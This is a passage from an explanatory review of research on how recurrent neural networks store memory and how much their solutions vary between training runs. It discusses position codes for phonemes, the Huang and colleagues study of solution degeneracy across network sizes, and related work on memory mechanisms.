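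Later phonemes had a smaller effect on the hidden state, as in a magnitude code. But the same phoneme's effect also had a different direction at each position. These directions were similar at neighbouring positions and almost at right angles at distant ones.

The researchers tested several codes by changing one phoneme in the hidden state to make the network repeat a made-up word. A test for separate directions never succeeded with single positions and succeeded 17% of the time with pairs of positions. The magnitude test of Csordás and colleagues succeeded 63% of the time, and a test that combined shrinking with rotation succeeded 72% of the time. Most of the improvement was at later positions, where shrinking alone leaves little difference between one position and the next.

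Direction and magnitude codes could therefore be two ends of a range. If the rotation from each position to the next were 90 degrees into unused dimensions, every position would have its own directions. Momeni and colleagues proposed testing whether the angle grows with network size. They studied only one trained network, so their result doesn't show whether size affects the code or how much the code varies between runs.

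### Measuring variation between runs

Five runs per size are enough to detect a large change in the code, but measuring variation between runs takes many more. Earlier work showed that this variation can be substantial. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) traced the solution of a two-neuron network back to its initial connections. It also sorted the solutions to each of several tasks into a few types, partly by testing how the networks extrapolated beyond their training.

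Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent neural networks on four tasks. In the flip-flop task, the network must remember the last non-zero input on each of several channels. In delayed discrimination, it compares two pulses separated by a delay. The other two tasks are to produce a wave of a given frequency and to track position from the speed and direction of movement.

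The revised version of 2025 covers 3,400 networks, with 50 training runs for each combination of task and settings. Its main experiments on size used 64, 128 and 256 hidden units, which makes 600 networks across the four tasks. Huang and colleagues measured variation in three ways:

- **Behaviour:** how much the networks' errors differed when a trial or delay was twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** how differently their hidden states changed over time. The method fits a rule that predicts each network's next state from its recent ones, then rotates one network's rule to match the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference.
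- **Weights:** how far apart their recurrent weights were after the hidden units had been put in the best matching order.

The measure of dynamics ignores which hidden units are active. For example, two networks whose states move round a circle at the same speed count as alike even if they use different units, but they count as different if one moves twice as fast. As a check, the researchers compared two halves of the data from a single network and found differences about a tenth as large as those between separately trained networks.

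### Size, task complexity and feature learning

Harder tasks and more hidden units both made the dynamics more consistent, as did stronger feature learning, the opposite of lazy training. The effects on the weights were not all the same:

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights |
|---|---|---|
| More complex task | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises |
| More hidden units | Falls | Falls |

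Huang and colleagues made tasks more complex mainly by adding channels. A flip-flop network with three channels has to store any of eight combinations, and typically does so with eight stable states at the corners of a cube. Each further channel adds requirements that limit how the hidden state can behave. But the weights also have to move further from their random starting values, and the weights of networks with different starts end up further apart.

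Smieja found that parity has more distinct solutions when it has more inputs, which seems to conflict with this result, but the two studies increased difficulty in different ways. Huang and colleagues measured complexity by the amount of information in the inputs and outputs, and linked the fall in variation to the outputs. Parity always has a single yes-or-no output, so adding inputs doesn't add constraints from the output. Smieja also compared distances between hidden responses, not changes over time.

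Networks with more consistent dynamics didn't always behave more consistently. In the study's first version, networks trained on more complex tasks also differed less in their errors on longer trials. But stronger feature learning made those errors larger and more variable on three of the four tasks. The researchers suggested that the networks might have fitted the training task too closely.

### Separating size from feature learning

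Widening a network can also weaken feature learning, so Huang and colleagues used μP scaling to keep feature learning about equally strong at every width. They then measured how far training had moved each network from lazy learning, and on three of the tasks the distance hardly changed with width.

In delayed discrimination, the wider networks still learned slightly more lazily. Lazier learning should have made their dynamics vary more between runs, but the dynamics varied less, so the difference in feature learning can't explain the result. On the flip-flop task, a series of more closely spaced widths also showed variation falling as width increased.

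With ordinary scaling, larger networks were also more consistent on every task except the flip-flop. On that task, the widest networks learned much more lazily and their dynamics varied more. Testing only the flip-flop task without adjusting for width would have suggested that larger networks are less consistent.

The study's first version reported that larger networks varied more in both dynamics and weights, using delayed discrimination as its example. The change in scaling doesn't fully explain the reversal, because the revised version found that larger networks varied less on that task even with ordinary scaling. The later result is based on more networks and better controls, but the disagreement is a reason for an independent replication.

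The evidence from the weights is weaker than the evidence from the dynamics because the researchers divided the distance between two weight tables by the number of weights. With n hidden units and a typical difference of d between matching weights, the distance is about nd and there are n² weights, so the result is about d/n. If d stays the same, the result falls to a quarter when the network size increases from 64 to 256 units, even if the two networks being compared are unrelated. Some of the apparent agreement between larger networks may come from this division.

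When Huang and colleagues compared hidden responses without regard to their order in time, variation between runs no longer followed a uniform trend with network size. Larger networks can therefore be more alike in how their states change than in how they represent a given input.

### A different solution, found more consistently

Csordás and colleagues found that larger networks used a different code from smaller ones. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger networks were more alike, because that finding is about variation among networks of the same size.

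Suppose 90% of small networks use a magnitude code and the rest use a direction code, while 98% of large networks use a direction code. These are the chances that two randomly chosen networks use the same code:

| Networks compared | Chance of the same code |
|---|---|
| Two small networks | 82% |
| Two large networks | 96% |
| One small and one large | 12% |

After inspecting one network, a researcher could predict the code of another of the same size more confidently if both were large than if both were small, but could not safely apply the finding to networks of the other size. Conversely, if half the networks of every size used one code and half used the other, size would make no difference, but inspecting one network would not help predict another's code.

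The two studies don't prove that real networks follow the pattern in this table. They used different tasks and different kinds of recurrent network, and Huang and colleagues averaged the differences between networks of the same size without comparing networks of different sizes. Even the small networks were consistent in the repeat task, where the direction tests failed in all five runs at 48 and 64 units. An average difference can't show whether the networks form separate types, and Huang and colleagues left tasks with several distinct solutions to future work. A fuller experiment would train many networks at each size on one task, then compare them within and between sizes.

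### Other influences on the memory code

Size is one of several influences on how a recurrent network remembers. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) trained more than 35,000 networks to hold information over a delay and found two mechanisms. In one, the hidden state passes through a region where it changes very slowly. In the other, it moves around a closed loop. Which mechanism developed depended on the learning rate and the length of the delay. Adding a short period after the response could also change which mechanism was more common, so findings from a network trained on one version of a task may not apply to a network trained on a slightly different version.

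Some features of a solution can also recur across training runs more reliably than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures in networks trained with the same task and error measure, but in most runs the group of units that produced the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others. Only repeated training could distinguish this recurring feature from details specific to one network.

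Ordinary training can give consistent results even when other solutions exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new one if weighted sums of the earlier networks' activity could predict its activity. This produced solutions that ordinary training hadn't found. The new networks tended to hold information in patterns that changed over time, rather than in stable or slowly changing states. Some also performed better under difficult conditions outside their training.
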